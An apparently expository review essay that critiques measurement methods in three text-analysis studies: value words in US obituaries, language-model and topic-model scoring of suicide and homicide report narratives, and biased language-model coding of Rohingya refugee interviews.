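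Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested validity by comparing people's word counts with their answers to a values questionnaire. In participants' essays about their values and recent behaviour, the two measures correlated for seven of the ten values, at between 0.12 and 0.31. The correlations for security (0.00), power (−0.02) and conformity (0.07) were not statistically significant. The same three values failed this test on Facebook posts, as did benevolence. In both sets of texts, people who used many benevolence words scored at least as high on conformity as on benevolence. The researchers suggested that writing about kindness may partly be a way of fitting in, and that word counts are best treated as an indicator in their own right.

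These results matter for the obituaries because several of the main findings concern security, conformity and power. Even the seven successes don't apply directly to obituaries, because Ponizovskiy and colleagues measured the values of the person writing. A relative or funeral director usually writes an obituary about somebody else, so a word in it could reflect the writer's values, the dead person's values, or the conventions of obituaries. The obvious check would be to hand-code a sample and see whether each obituary credits the dead person with benevolence, tradition and so on, but Markowitz and colleagues do not describe one in the article.

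Their own examples show why it would help. "Surviving" is a security word, although in an obituary it usually introduces the relatives, as in "surviving are his wife and two sons". ("Survived" is probably not on the list, since almost every obituary would then count as mentioning security, and fewer than a quarter did.) "Served" counts as conformity in a sentence about the US Navy. "Strong" and "fight" count as power in a sentence about a woman's courage, and "health" counts as security in one about a woman with health problems. The last match is by design. The lists include both positive and negative words because Ponizovskiy and colleagues reasoned that people who care about security will write both "safe" and "dangerous" more often. This is sensible for blogs, where people write about what interests them, but less so for obituaries, where illness comes up as a cause of death.

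Ponizovskiy and colleagues advised users of the dictionary to first check it for words that might mislead in a particular kind of text. Markowitz and colleagues noticed that "Law", "Ward" and "Faith" are names as well as words in the dictionary. They removed first and last names, repeated their analyses of sex and age, and got consistent results. This addresses the problem well for those analyses, but they do not report repeating the prevalence figures or the comparisons before and after each crisis. All the published results include the names.

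### Funeral services and memorial trees

The word "service" is potentially a much larger problem than surnames. Three of the researchers give it as an example of a tradition word in *What 38 Million Obituaries Reveal About The Values Americans Cherish Most* (2025), an article for general readers in Religion Unplugged. An obituary may praise a person's years of service to a church, but it may also announce a funeral service. The second use is little evidence of what the person valued.

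*Equal in ashes?*, a study of lifespan in the Austrian region of Vorarlberg, lists the time and place of the funeral among the standard contents of local newspaper obituaries. American obituaries often announce funerals too, so part of the 80% probably comes from these announcements. The size of that part is unknown because the researchers do not separate the two senses in the article. They could do so fairly easily by removing "funeral service", "memorial service" and similar phrases, then counting again.

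Some benevolence words have the same weakness. The Religion Unplugged article mentions "love", "family" and "sympathy". In an obituary, "sympathy" normally concerns the mourners, and "family" can appear in a sentence such as "The family will receive friends at noon", which describes the arrangements and not how the dead person behaved.

The second part of the study started from the texts instead of a list. The researchers took a random 1% sample (382,456 obituaries), balanced by sex and year, and used the Meaning Extraction Method, which works much like a topic model, to find single words and short phrases that tended to appear in the same texts. They kept the ten strongest themes, which included education ("high school"), military service, affection for the dead person ("beloved wife") and ways of remembering them ("plant tree").

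It isn't clear who wrote "plant tree". Some families ask mourners to plant a tree, but a website or funeral home might also add a standard invitation to buy one. If so, the theme would reflect advertising and would not be evidence of how families remember the dead. Nobody has published a check of this. A researcher with access to the data could test whether the same sentence appears word for word in thousands of obituaries, and whether it first appeared on a particular date.

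The researchers reported that the themes correlated only modestly with the values, at 0.294 or less, and took this to mean that the two were independent. The largest correlation is small, but it is larger than any of the differences between men and women in the same study. The themes are therefore useful for showing what the value words refer to, especially for military service.

### Before and after three crises

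Markowitz and colleagues compared obituaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the financial crisis of 2008, and the start of COVID-19. For each event, they averaged the scores over the two preceding months as a baseline, then averaged the scores from the event up to a week later, up to a month later, and so on. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

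After September 11, security words fell by 0.02 to 0.04, while tradition words rose by 0.03 in the first weeks and by 0.09 over the first year. Benevolence rose by similar amounts. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, achievement words fell by 0.01. The changes during the pandemic were far larger. Benevolence was down by 0.18 after a month, 0.37 after three months, and 0.20 after four years. Tradition fell by 0.35 in the first three months but was 0.17 above its baseline after four years.

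With this many records, statistical significance means very little. The comparison six months after the Lehman collapse involved more than 1.1 million obituaries, enough for a d of 0.01 to give p < 0.001. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.01 means that a random obituary from after the collapse would have a lower achievement score than a random one from before it about 50.3% of the time. For the largest drop in benevolence, the figure would be about 60%. The researchers acknowledged that their effects were small, but argued that small effects can still reveal durable cultural habits. That may be so, but a small bias could also produce effects of this size.

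In every period after September 11, obituaries from New York State scored higher on benevolence than those from elsewhere, with a d of 0.20 to 0.32. But the researchers did not subtract a baseline from before the attacks, and New York obituaries may already have contained more benevolence words in August. This comparison therefore can't show that the changes were especially strong in New York, as the Religion Unplugged article says.

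### Who was in the collection

The obituary counts in the study's figure captions suggest that the collection itself was changing. The two months before September 11 contain 35,976 obituaries, or about 18,000 a month. By the second half of the following year, the rate was about 43,000 a month. Deaths in the United States did not more than double, so Legacy.com must have been adding newspapers or other sources. New York's share of the obituaries fell from 7.2% in the first week to 4.5% over the full year.

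If the newspapers that joined the collection in 2002 preferred "he is survived by" to "surviving are", security words would become rarer without any change in families' values. Nobody has tested this inference from the numbers, but a change of 0.04 would not require many such newspapers. Coverage was much steadier around the 2008 collapse, rising from 128,000 obituaries a month to roughly 145,000, and that crisis had the smallest effects.

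The strangest figures are for the pandemic, where the two-month baseline contains 28,947 obituaries, about as many as the 28,846 in the single week that followed. The 2008 baseline, also two months long, contains 256,735. Perhaps most records from late 2019 are missing, the baseline actually covers about one week, or the caption is wrong. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. Every pandemic result is a difference from this baseline, so it matters which explanation is right.

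The numbers kept changing after that. Each published result averages all the data since January 10, 2020, the researchers' starting date, but the captions make it possible to estimate each later period separately by subtracting the earlier ones. The estimates below assume that the spread of the scores stayed about the same, and rounding could shift them by up to about 0.03.

| Period after January 10, 2020 | Obituaries per month | Benevolence, compared with baseline | Tradition, compared with baseline |
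|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 150,000 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Months 2–3 | 231,000 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Months 4–6 | 117,000 | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| Months 7–12 | 117,000 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| Year 2 | 222,000 | −0.21 | +0.29 |
| Year 3 | 208,000 | −0.23 | +0.25 |
| Year 4 | 208,000 | −0.20 | +0.22 |

Markowitz and colleagues reported that benevolence fell after the pandemic began and never recovered. On these estimates, it was back at its baseline from April 2020 to January 2021, when the pandemic was most disruptive, and then fell again. Benevolence was near the baseline when the collection included about 117,000 obituaries a month and clearly below it when the collection included more. One explanation is that some large source, perhaps one that supplies short notices with few affectionate words, was present in only some periods. Seven rough estimates are not enough to establish this, but a researcher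 with the data could test it by following only the newspapers and funeral homes that appear throughout.

The timing also fits poorly with a pandemic explanation. Benevolence was already down by 0.18 in the month to February 10, 2020, several weeks before the first American lockdowns. The Religion Unplugged article dates the fall from March 2020, which would fit the pandemic better but does not match the study's one-month result. The researchers suggested that isolation had made it harder for families to describe caring behaviour, but they called this speculative and made no claim about causes. Isolation can't account for a fall in January, or for the near-normal scores in the rest of 2020.

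Changes in tradition match the timing of the pandemic somewhat better. Tradition stayed low through the spring and early summer of 2020, when many families could not hold a normal funeral, and recovered later. That is roughly what one would expect if "service" mostly refers to funerals. But tradition had begun to fall before the lockdowns, and "ceremony" was more common in the pandemic's first year than in its second, the opposite of what one would expect if funeral restrictions explained the pattern. Families may have written that a ceremony would have to wait. The words most characteristic of the second year included "Allah" and "Islam". The researchers read this as a turn to more specific religious language, though it could equally mean that more obituaries of Muslims had entered the collection.

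A baseline covering only November to early January includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, so comparing it with a whole year mixes any effect of the season with any effect of the pandemic. *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, 2026) analysed questionnaires that 31,981 people in the United States filled in between 2007 and 2020. Four of Schwartz's values, including benevolence and achievement, rose and fell twice a year, and the cycles persisted whichever year the researchers left out. Obituaries may not follow the same cycles as questionnaire answers.

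A form of null data would remedy both problems. The researchers could repeat the whole comparison starting on January 10 of ordinary years such as 2015, 2016 and 2017. If drops of 0.2 turn up in those years too, the one in 2020 needs no special explanation.

### Men, women and age

The comparisons between men and women don't depend on any baseline, and changes in coverage affect them less, since every source publishes obituaries of both. Men's obituaries contained more words for conformity (r = 0.136), achievement (0.081) and power (0.063). Women's contained more for hedonism (0.079) and benevolence (0.077). These associations are weak, and even for conformity, sex accounts for less than 2% of the variation between obituaries.

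The conformity result surprised the researchers because women are commonly stereotyped as more compliant than men. They found that the words involved were often "served", "law" and "directions", and that obituaries with a military theme scored higher on conformity. They concluded that the scores reflected duty and respect for social order, which fits a conventional image of men.

A simpler reading is that many of the men had been in the armed forces and their families mentioned it. The pattern would then reflect something true about the men's lives, but "conformity" would be the wrong name for it. This would also help explain why conformity rose more steeply with age for men than for women, since the older men were from generations that the United States drafted. The researchers could check by removing "served", or by comparing only people whose obituaries don't mention the military.

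The program would count the word "law" in terms for relatives by marriage, such as "son in law", and perhaps in "son-in-law", depending on how it treats hyphens. Old people tend to have more sons-in-law than young people, and older people of both sexes scored higher on conformity. Whether these terms contribute to that result is untested.

Older people also scored higher on tradition (0.119) and lower on self-direction (−0.187) and benevolence (−0.126). The comparison can't separate growing older from belonging to an earlier generation, so it can't show whether people become more traditional with age or whether their families see them that way. The researchers adjusted for the year of publication, but among people who die in the same year, a 90-year-old was born 40 years before a 50-year-old.

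According to the researchers, the differences between the sexes show that stereotypes persist in people's obituaries. Markowitz told MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, that obituaries provide information about "how societies value different kinds of lives". If the subject is how people are remembered, the study is meant to measure the writers' choices, and it doesn't matter that these may misrepresent the dead. A consistent tendency to write about men's achievements and women's kindness would be a real finding even if the men and women had lived identical lives.

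However, many women who died in these years had spent decades at home while their husbands had careers, so an accurate obituary would mention his job and her family. In one of the researchers' examples of benevolence, the matching words seem to include "wife" and "mother", which describe a woman's place in her family rather than how she treated them. To show that stereotypes influenced the obituaries, one would need to compare men and women with similar lives, but the data did not include occupation.

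An earlier study, *Obituaries of Female and Male Leaders From 1974 to 2016*, came closer to such a comparison. It used obituaries of leaders, all written by the organisations they had worked for. The texts came from the same four German-language newspapers every six years, and the researchers chose the issues by a fixed rule, so changes in coverage could not be mistaken for changes in attitude. They concluded that beliefs about what women and men are like had changed since 1974, but beliefs about what they should be like had stayed much the same. The researchers found few women, even after searching every issue in the relevant years, and employers may not write as families do. Still, the careful choice of obituaries makes a difference between the sexes easier to interpret here than in 38 million texts of mixed origin.

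*Mapping Human Values*, a study by Mark Alfano and colleagues that used obituaries to inform social marketing, connects concrete preferences to broader values in a network, since people who hold one value tend to hold certain others. By contrast, the Personal Values Dictionary assigns each word to only one value. This keeps the ten counts separate, which helps with the statistics, but "served" has to be treated the same way whether it describes a sailor's military service, a church treasurer's work or lunch at a funeral.

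### Obituaries written by AI

AI is starting to supply the value words in obituaries. Funeral directors increasingly ask relatives if they want an AI tool to write the text, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025). Passare, a funeral-software company, said its tool had written tens of thousands of obituaries in a few years. Some families use a chatbot themselves. VICE's *AI Is Now Writing Obituaries* describes a 55-year-old man who used ChatGPT to write his mother's obituary and said he had emptied his soul "into the prompt".

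Passare's tool can't have had much effect on the study as a whole. Even 50,000 obituaries would be about 0.1% of the collection, though they would fall mostly in its last few years. Nobody knows how many families used other tools, but even a small share could affect the smallest results. If 1% of a year's obituaries came from a model and scored one standard deviation higher on benevolence, that year's average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, as much as achievement fell after the financial crisis.

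A family normally gives a model names, dates and a few facts, and the model turns them into prose. Words such as "devoted" and "caring" may then come from the model's usual way of writing obituaries, and differences in how men and women are described could come from stereotypes it learned. A relative who reads and approves the text still makes a choice, but a weaker one than choosing the words.

Donna Guthrie, who had recently turned 80, asked ChatGPT to write her obituary, according to Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026). Such an obituary would record how she wanted people to remember her. Markowitz and colleagues studied obituaries because they record how other people remember the dead, but counting words does not distinguish between the two kinds of text.

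Researchers who collect obituaries from the open web also risk including the same death several times in slightly different words. Willison (2024) drew attention to websites that use AI to rewrite other people's obituaries for search traffic, often inaccurately. Markowitz and colleagues obtained their texts directly from Legacy.com, which should have kept out most of these rewritten copies.

Future researchers could look for AI's influence by tracking stock phrases in obituaries, starting before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A better test would compare funeral homes that adopted a writing tool on a known date with similar homes nearby that did not. If benevolence words jump in the first group's obituaries in the month of adoption and stay level in the second group's, the change came from the software.

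## Circumstances of death in US violent-death reports

When somebody in the United States dies by suicide or homicide, officials write reports to establish what happened and what led up to it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, collects these reports in the National Violent Death Reporting System. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, 2026) states that the system recorded 72,093 deaths from the 50 states and the District of Columbia in 2023, of which 44,966 were suicides. Researchers search the reports for circumstances that often precede a death, such as an eviction or an untreated illness, hoping that somebody could step in earlier.

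### How a report is made

Police and a coroner or medical examiner first investigate the death by examining the scene and the body and talking to people who knew the dead person. They keep separate files. State health workers called abstractors then read both files and the death certificate, fill in hundreds of coded fields, and write two short narratives, one mainly from the police file and one mainly from the coroner's or medical examiner's.

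Information can be lost at every stage. If a man's sister tells an officer that he had hardly slept for a month, a researcher will learn this only if the officer writes it down, the police send their file to the state, and the abstractor includes it in the narrative. Procedures for investigating deaths also vary by state, and offices differ in funding and training. In *Research utility and limitations of textual data*, Dang, Kahsay and colleagues (2023) reviewed 111 studies that used the narratives and found that variability in the texts was a common problem.

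The coded fields also lose information because, for most circumstances, an abstractor can enter only "yes" or a single combined answer, "no, not available, or unknown". *Types of suicide pacts* notes that a "yes" is probably right, but the combined answer may not mean that the circumstance was absent. This affects even simple percentages. Fowler and colleagues report that 50.3% of people who died by suicide in 2023 had a diagnosed mental health problem, but this excludes the 15% of suicides with no known circumstances. Including those suicides in the total lowers the figure to 42.9%.

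### Finding 225 topics

To find themes that the coded fields miss, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues trained a word embedding on 568,262 narratives about 307,249 deaths between 2003 and 2017. They then used a program to find 225 points in the embedding space, so that every word could be rebuilt as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Each point is a topic, and the words nearest to it show what it is about. They chose 225 by weighing how coherent the topics were, how distinct they were, and how well they accounted for the whole embedding.

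To find the topics in a narrative, the program slides a window along the text. For each window, it averages the embeddings of the words, giving common words less weight, subtracts what nearly all windows have in common, and assigns the window to the nearest topic. It counts a death as having a topic if it assigns any window in either narrative to that topic. Because every window is assigned to some topic, a longer narrative has more chances of being assigned any particular one.

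Some of the labels, which the researchers chose from the 25 nearest terms, fit only part of their topic. The top terms for "cleanliness" include "unkempt" and "filthy" but also "tidy", so a passage assigned to this topic may describe a person or home as either clean or dirty. The top terms for "suspicion and paranoia" are "conspiring against" and "plotting against", followed by "restraining order filed against" and "belittled". Someone who says that a restraining order was filed against him may be stating a fact. Anyone counting this topic as a symptom would need to read a random sample of the passages assigned to it.

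The main numerical check concerned gender. The usual method is to subtract the embeddings of masculine words such as "he" from those of feminine words such as "she". This gives a direction in the embedding space, and the more closely a topic points along it, the more feminine its language. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues ranked the 225 topics by how feminine their language was, and again by how much more often each appeared in narratives about women than in narratives about men. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69.

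That result is good evidence that the gender direction works as intended, and the direction would be useful in a collection that didn't record people's sex. But the result doesn't test the labels, because replacing all 225 of them with numbers would leave the correlation at 0.69. The two rankings also aren't independent, because both come from the same narratives, and a narrative about a woman is full of the word "she". Topics common in women's narratives will therefore tend to lie near feminine words, whether women's lives differed from men's or abstractors wrote about them differently.

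For some topics, other evidence helps to separate these explanations. The most feminine topic was sedatives and pain medication, with odds of appearing 2.5 times as high for women as for men after adjustment for age, race, manner of death and word count. Fowler and colleagues report that poisoning accounted for 28.5% of women's suicides and 6.5% of men's in 2023. Investigators establish the cause of death by examination, so this difference is unlikely to come from the writers' habits. The seventh most masculine topic, games, has no such support. It covers both video games and dangerous play, and could reflect how young men died or merely what they were doing that day.

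### Who gets a longer report

In *Not discussed*, Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021) measured how much abstractors had written about 233,108 suicides and deaths of undetermined intent. The police narrative was missing for 19.8% of them and the coroner's for 5.2%. The researchers counted a narrative as missing if it had fewer than 31 characters, since texts that short were notes like "No report at this time".

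Narratives were missing more often for some groups than for others. American Indian and Alaska Native people had 2.3 times the odds of White people of lacking a coroner's narrative, and 1.65 times the odds of lacking a police narrative. Black, Hispanic and Asian people were more likely than White people to lack a police narrative but less likely to lack a coroner's. People with more education were less likely to lack either. Narratives about older people, men and people with less education tended to be shorter. Coroners' narratives about Black people were 6% shorter than those about White people, after adjustment for state, year, place of death and whether there was an autopsy.

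The racial gap looks larger before adjustment. Of the coroners' narratives about Black people, 39% are in the shortest third of all coroners' narratives and 27% are in the longest third. Geography probably explains part of the gap, because differences between states account for about 35% of the variation in length among coroners' narratives and 43% among police narratives. A national comparison of Black and White people therefore partly compares states that keep different kinds of records.

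As with short obituaries, a theme can look rarer in a group simply because abstractors wrote less about its members. Parker (2025), in *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives*, gives median police narratives of 98 words for Black homicide victims and 132 for White victims. (These figures probably cover only people shot by police, since the median for all the homicides was about 80 words.) Suppose that money worries were equally common in both groups, that abstractors mentioned them at the same rate per word, and that they appeared in 20% of the 132-word narratives. The share of 98-word narratives that mention them would be:

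1 − 0.80^(98/132) ≈ 0.15

The theme would appear to be a quarter rarer among Black victims, even though their lives were no different. With the 6% gap that Mezuk and colleagues found, a 20% rate would fall only to about 19%. A missing narrative has a larger effect. If each narrative had an independent 20% chance of mentioning money worries, the chance of at least one mention would be 36% for people with both narratives and 20% for people with only one.

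Researchers often deal with this by adjusting for word count, as Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues did for individual topics. But what happened can also affect the length of a narrative. An abstractor has more to write about a woman with three hospital stays and a custody dispute than about a man whose family had noticed nothing. Adjusting for length would then remove part of a real difference. It would be better to start with people whose hospital records show a diagnosis and count how often the narratives mention it in each group. Any difference would have to come from the investigation or the writing.

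Mezuk and colleagues could not tell why the narratives differed in length, and they pointed out that a short narrative isn't necessarily a poor one. For example, police may be called less often to the deaths of old people.

### Do states code alike?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes*, tested the coded fields using 267,804 suicides from 2003 to 2020. They trained a language model to read the narratives and predict whether abstractors had coded a recent crisis in the person's family relationships, mental health or physical health. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number between 0 and 1:

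F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If every state coded in the same way, a model trained on other states' records should do about as well in Ohio as one also trained on Ohio's. Adding a state's own records to the training data raised F1 by 5.4% in that state and lowered it by 1.1% elsewhere. For physical health crises, 36 of 43 states gained from having their own records included, but only about a third did for the other two kinds of crisis. These gains don't prove that abstractors in different states apply different standards, because a model could also benefit from learning local phrases and abbreviations.

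The researchers flagged 159 of Ohio's 1,077 codes for family crises because those codes repeatedly conflicted with the model's output. Two trained readers, who agreed well with each other (kappa 0.89), reread the narratives and found that 89 of the flagged codes were wrong. In 87 of those cases, the narrative described a crisis that the abstractor had not coded. This is good evidence that a narrative can contain something the codes leave out. It doesn't show that Ohio's coding is worse than other states', because the readers checked only flagged codes from one state.

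Each state must have other abstractors recode at least 5% of its cases. This should reveal careless coding, but not a convention that all of the state's abstractors share.

### Scoring 72,585 suicides for psychiatric symptoms

Cochran, Chance and colleagues (2026), in *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide*, suspected that the codes miss mental illness on a much larger scale. They had a language model score the narratives of 72,585 suicides from 2020 and 2021 for symptoms. Their university exempted the study from ethics review because it concerned only the dead. The CDC doesn't allow researchers to store the narratives in the cloud, and the team ran a small model, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on its own computer.

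The scores followed the Research Domain Criteria, a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health that describes how well a person is functioning in six areas instead of giving a diagnosis. The areas are negative valence (states such as hopelessness and loss), positive valence (reward and motivation), arousal, social processes, cognition, and movement and sensation. The model scored each area from 0 to 10. The researchers defined 4 to 6 as moderate symptoms requiring treatment, and 7 to 9 as severe symptoms requiring hospitalisation.

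About 90% of the people had a high score (4 or more) in at least one area, whichever narrative the model read. Abstractors had coded a mental health problem for 44.4%, an alcohol or drug problem for 27.5%, and depressed mood for 27.9%. Nearly all the people with a high score had one for negative valence (62,001 of 62,139 in the coroners' narratives). The average negative valence score was above 7, so the model rated the typical person as needing a hospital.

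The researchers argue convincingly that the codes undercount mental illness. Under the CDC's manual, abstractors can code a mental health problem only when there is evidence of a diagnosis or treatment, which leaves out people who never sought care. They can code depressed mood only if the records use words such as "sad" or "despondent", not "anxious" or "agitated". An Oregon study that linked the state's reports to other records also suggested that the system misses diagnoses and treatment. In psychological autopsies, researchers reconstruct a person's state of mind before death, often by interviewing relatives. More than 87% of the people who died by suicide in these studies had signs of a mental or substance use disorder.

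That 87% includes alcohol and drug problems, so it should be compared with the share of people coded with either a mental health problem or an alcohol or drug problem, not with the 44% for mental health alone. Cochran and colleagues don't report that share, but the correlation they report between the two codes (0.14) implies it is about 57%. The gap is still large, and the abstractors' strict rules could explain much of it.

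But the model's scores could be wrong even if the codes are too low. A program that gave every narrative a 7 would find illness in 100% of suicides, and 100% is also closer to 87% than 57% is. The scores are useful only if they distinguish people who were ill from people who were not.

Cochran and colleagues tested this mainly by correlating the scores with the abstractors' codes, using phi, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Phi between negative valence and a coded mental health problem was 0.11 in the police narratives and 0.20 in the coroners'. The highest phi in the study, 0.36, was between positive valence and alcohol or drug problems. The researchers had told the model in the prompt that substance use can count as a positive valence symptom, which accounts for some of that agreement.

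Phi can't reach 1 when one variable is far more common than the other, so correlations this low don't necessarily mean that the model agrees poorly with the codes. If 90% of people have a positive score and 44% have the code, the highest possible phi is about 0.30, even if every person with the code has a positive score. A phi of 0.20 would then mean positive scores for about 97% of people with a coded problem and 85% of people without one. The model agrees with the codes about as well as is possible for a measure that is positive for nearly everyone. Because positive scores are so common, they give little information about any one person.

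The scores and codes also show opposite patterns by age. Abstractors coded depressed mood most often for people aged 65 and over (30.6%) and least often for those aged 25 to 44 (25.9%). In the coroners' narratives, the model gave high negative valence scores to 83% of the older group and 93% of the younger one. Negative valence is broader than depression, so both patterns could be correct. But narratives about older people are also shorter, which may still affect the scores after adjustment for word count.

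### A cue in the prompt

The researchers' prompt described each text as "a brief narrative from a postmortem review of a suicide". An invented narrative might read, "Neighbour asked police to check on the man, who had died at home. No note. Family unaware of any problems." It records no symptoms, so a careful reader would score it 0. A model told that the death was a suicide may infer that the man felt hopeless and score it 7. He may well have felt hopeless, but the model's inference comes from the way he died. If the model treats suicide itself as a symptom, it will find severe symptoms in any study of suicides.

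The prompt also instructed the model to use only the information in the narrative, which may have limited the problem, but nobody has published a test of how much. Rescoring the same narratives with "a suicide" changed to "a death" in the prompt would be easy, but a small change in the scores would not rule out the same inference, because most narratives make clear that the death was a suicide. Scoring the narratives for which abstractors recorded no circumstances would be more revealing, since high scores there would suggest that the model was inferring symptoms from the death.

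Cochran and colleagues list three limitations: they used an unmodified model without giving it scored examples, the records come from many abstractors with uneven sources, and they compared people only by sex and age. They say gaps in the records may have led them to underestimate symptoms, but they don't discuss whether the prompt led them to overestimate.

The paper also doesn't report that clinicians scored any of the narratives. The researchers asked the model to describe the framework and confirm that it was in the training data, and they measured the model's confidence in each score. A model can pass these checks and still score narratives inaccurately. The paper also cites earlier studies in which similar methods predicted length of stay or admission among psychiatric patients. Those studies used hospital notes and a different model, so they don't show that a 7 on a police narrative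 means the same as a 7 on a hospital chart. This also weakens the claim that symptom levels were similar to those of psychiatric inpatients.

Researchers could compare suicides with homicides and accidental shootings from the same system. They would delete every sentence that shows how the person died, then have the model score the rest without telling it the type of death. If 90% of the suicides and 20% of the accidents scored 4 or more, the model would be detecting something specific to suicide. If 80% of the accidents also scored that high, it would be finding distress in any grim report.

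Even this comparison would be slightly unfair, because investigators ask different questions about different deaths. After an apparent suicide, they ask the family about mood and treatment, while after a homicide they look for a suspect. In Parker's data, abstractors had coded a mental health problem for 2.7% of people shot dead by someone other than a police officer, which is surely lower than the true share in any large group of adults.

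Deaths of undetermined intent are closer to suicides, since investigators have usually considered suicide. But *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths* links documented psychiatric history to whether officials classify a drug death as suicide or undetermined. Recorded psychiatric illness would then be more common among suicides partly because it had helped officials decide that those deaths were suicides.

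To settle the matter, researchers would have to interview the families of people who died by suicide and of similar people who died suddenly from other causes, using the same questions and format for both groups. Clinicians who didn't know how each person had died could score the same texts as the model. This would be expensive, but a few hundred deaths would probably be enough to show whether the 90% figure is roughly right.

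### Checking models against human codes

*Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models directly with the abstractors on 50 coded fields. For each field, the researchers chose 500 narratives, half of them coded "yes", and gave the models the CDC's definitions. A model that guessed would therefore agree with the codes 50% of the time, which makes kappa easy to calculate. The table shows two sizes of Llama 3, and its figures for single fields are midpoints of the published ranges.

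| Field | 70 billion parameters: agreement | Kappa | 8 billion parameters: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 fields | 85% | 0.7 | 71% | 0.4 |
| Mental health problem | 67% | 0.3 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Depressed mood | 73% | 0.5 | 57% | 0.1 |

The smaller model, which is from the same family and the same size as the one Cochran and colleagues used, did little better than guessing on depressed mood. This is only indirect evidence about their study, because following the CDC's definitions is a different task from scoring symptoms. Llama 3 also dates from 2024, and newer models that can run on a local computer would probably do better.

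The larger model's mistakes are more worrying for symptom scoring. Ranjit and colleagues read 50 narratives in which it had wrongly reported a mental health problem or depressed mood. In 70% of them, it had cited problems such as money trouble, drug use or conflict with other people, which do not count as evidence of a mental health problem under the CDC's guidelines. Because such problems are common in reports about suicide, a model that treats them as signs of mental illness will often report illness without valid evidence.

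The abstractors also made mistakes. A suicide prevention expert on the team reread 300 narratives for six fields with low agreement, without seeing either set of codes. Where the model and the abstractor disagreed, the expert found the abstractor's code inconsistent with the narrative 38% of the time, so the abstractor was right more often than the model, but not by a wide margin. Where they agreed, the expert still rejected the code 13% of the time. An agreement score for these fields therefore reflects errors by both the model and the abstractors. The researchers advised against using models as a second check on mental health fields.

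Models do better on concrete events. The larger Llama model agreed with abstractors more than 95% of the time on whether somebody had fired a gun by accident. In *Identifying Rare Circumstances Preceding Female Firearm Suicides*, Zhou, Prater and colleagues (2023) hand-coded nine rare circumstances in the reports of 1,462 women and tested a Google model with 20 billion parameters. F1 was above 0.8 for sleep problems and sexual violence, each present in about 3% of the reports, but close to 0 for bullying, which only 1.6% mentioned. Each test therefore contained about a dozen bullying cases, and the researchers also suspected that their one-line question had been too vague.

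Parker tested whether a small model trained on abstractors' codes was equally accurate across groups at identifying facts about homicides, such as whether a death was a drive-by shooting. Its F1 differed by 0.2 to 0.25 between racial and ethnic groups, and by 0.12 to 0.2 between men and women. These gaps could reflect a serious bias or differences in how common the circumstances are, since F1 falls when a circumstance is rarer. Drive-by shootings made up 16% of the homicides of Hispanic people and 3% of those of White people. If a model found 80% of the drive-by shootings in both groups and wrongly flagged 5% of the other deaths in both, its F1 would be about 0.77 for Hispanic victims and 0.44 for White victims. Reporting recall and the false alarm rate for each group would show whether the model performs differently between them.

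Ranjit and colleagues also searched for contact with lawyers and other legal professionals, a circumstance that has no coded field. An expert and two trained students first coded 634 narratives by hand, with high agreement. The best model's F1 against their codes, averaged over three categories, was 0.80. The model found evidence of such contact in 12.7% of all 756,000 suicide narratives. The researchers suggest that training lawyers to recognise clients at risk could prevent deaths. But in nearly all of these narratives, the model had inferred the contact from something else, such as a custody battle. Only 0.53% mentioned it explicitly. The custody battles may be real and important, but it is still unknown how many of these people had a lawyer who could have noticed anything.

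## Interviews with Rohingya refugees: coding errors that depend on who is speaking

In interviews, unlike death reports, people describe their own troubles, but a coder still has to decide what each answer means and may understand some speakers better than others. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested language models for this problem on 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar, the district of Bangladesh where many Rohingya live in camps after fleeing Myanmar. The interviewers asked refugees, and Bangladeshis living nearby, what they hoped for their eldest child.

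An average interview had about 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words each. People spoke Rohingya or Bengali, the transcripts were in Bengali, and the researchers worked with machine translations into English. Rohingya speakers' words were therefore translated twice and Bengali speakers' words once.

Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer. The study uses 19 of the codes they developed by closely reading some of the transcripts. The codes separate ambitions, which are concrete (becoming a doctor), from aspirations, which concern values (living with dignity). Others cover parents' ability to help, such as whether they had the money or knew what steps to take.

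### What the language models got wrong

Ashwin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each code, they gave the models a definition and four worked examples, and asked them to explain their reading before answering. They compared the results with iQual, their own method, which trains a small separate classifier for each code on the sociologists' coding. They held back 200 coded interviews for the test.

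The average F1 was 0.54 for iQual, 0.41 for ChatGPT, and below 0.3 for both versions of Llama. These versions of ChatGPT and Llama are long obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT's codes were right 90.9% of the time, which is higher than its F1 only because most of the codes are rare.

The language models applied most codes too often, some much more so than others. The ratio of secular to religious aspirations was about 1.2 in the sociologists' coding and about 3 in ChatGPT's.

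The researchers then used regression to test whether the speaker's traits, such as refugee status, education, income, or the sex of the eldest child, predicted a model's errors. If the errors were random, none of these traits should predict them. The researchers found a link for only one of the 19 codes with iQual, which is about what chance would produce, but for many codes with the language models.

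Some of these errors changed the conclusions. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low ambitions for their child's education more often than their Bangladeshi neighbours did, but ChatGPT's codes showed no significant difference. ChatGPT's codes also showed that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' codes did not support.

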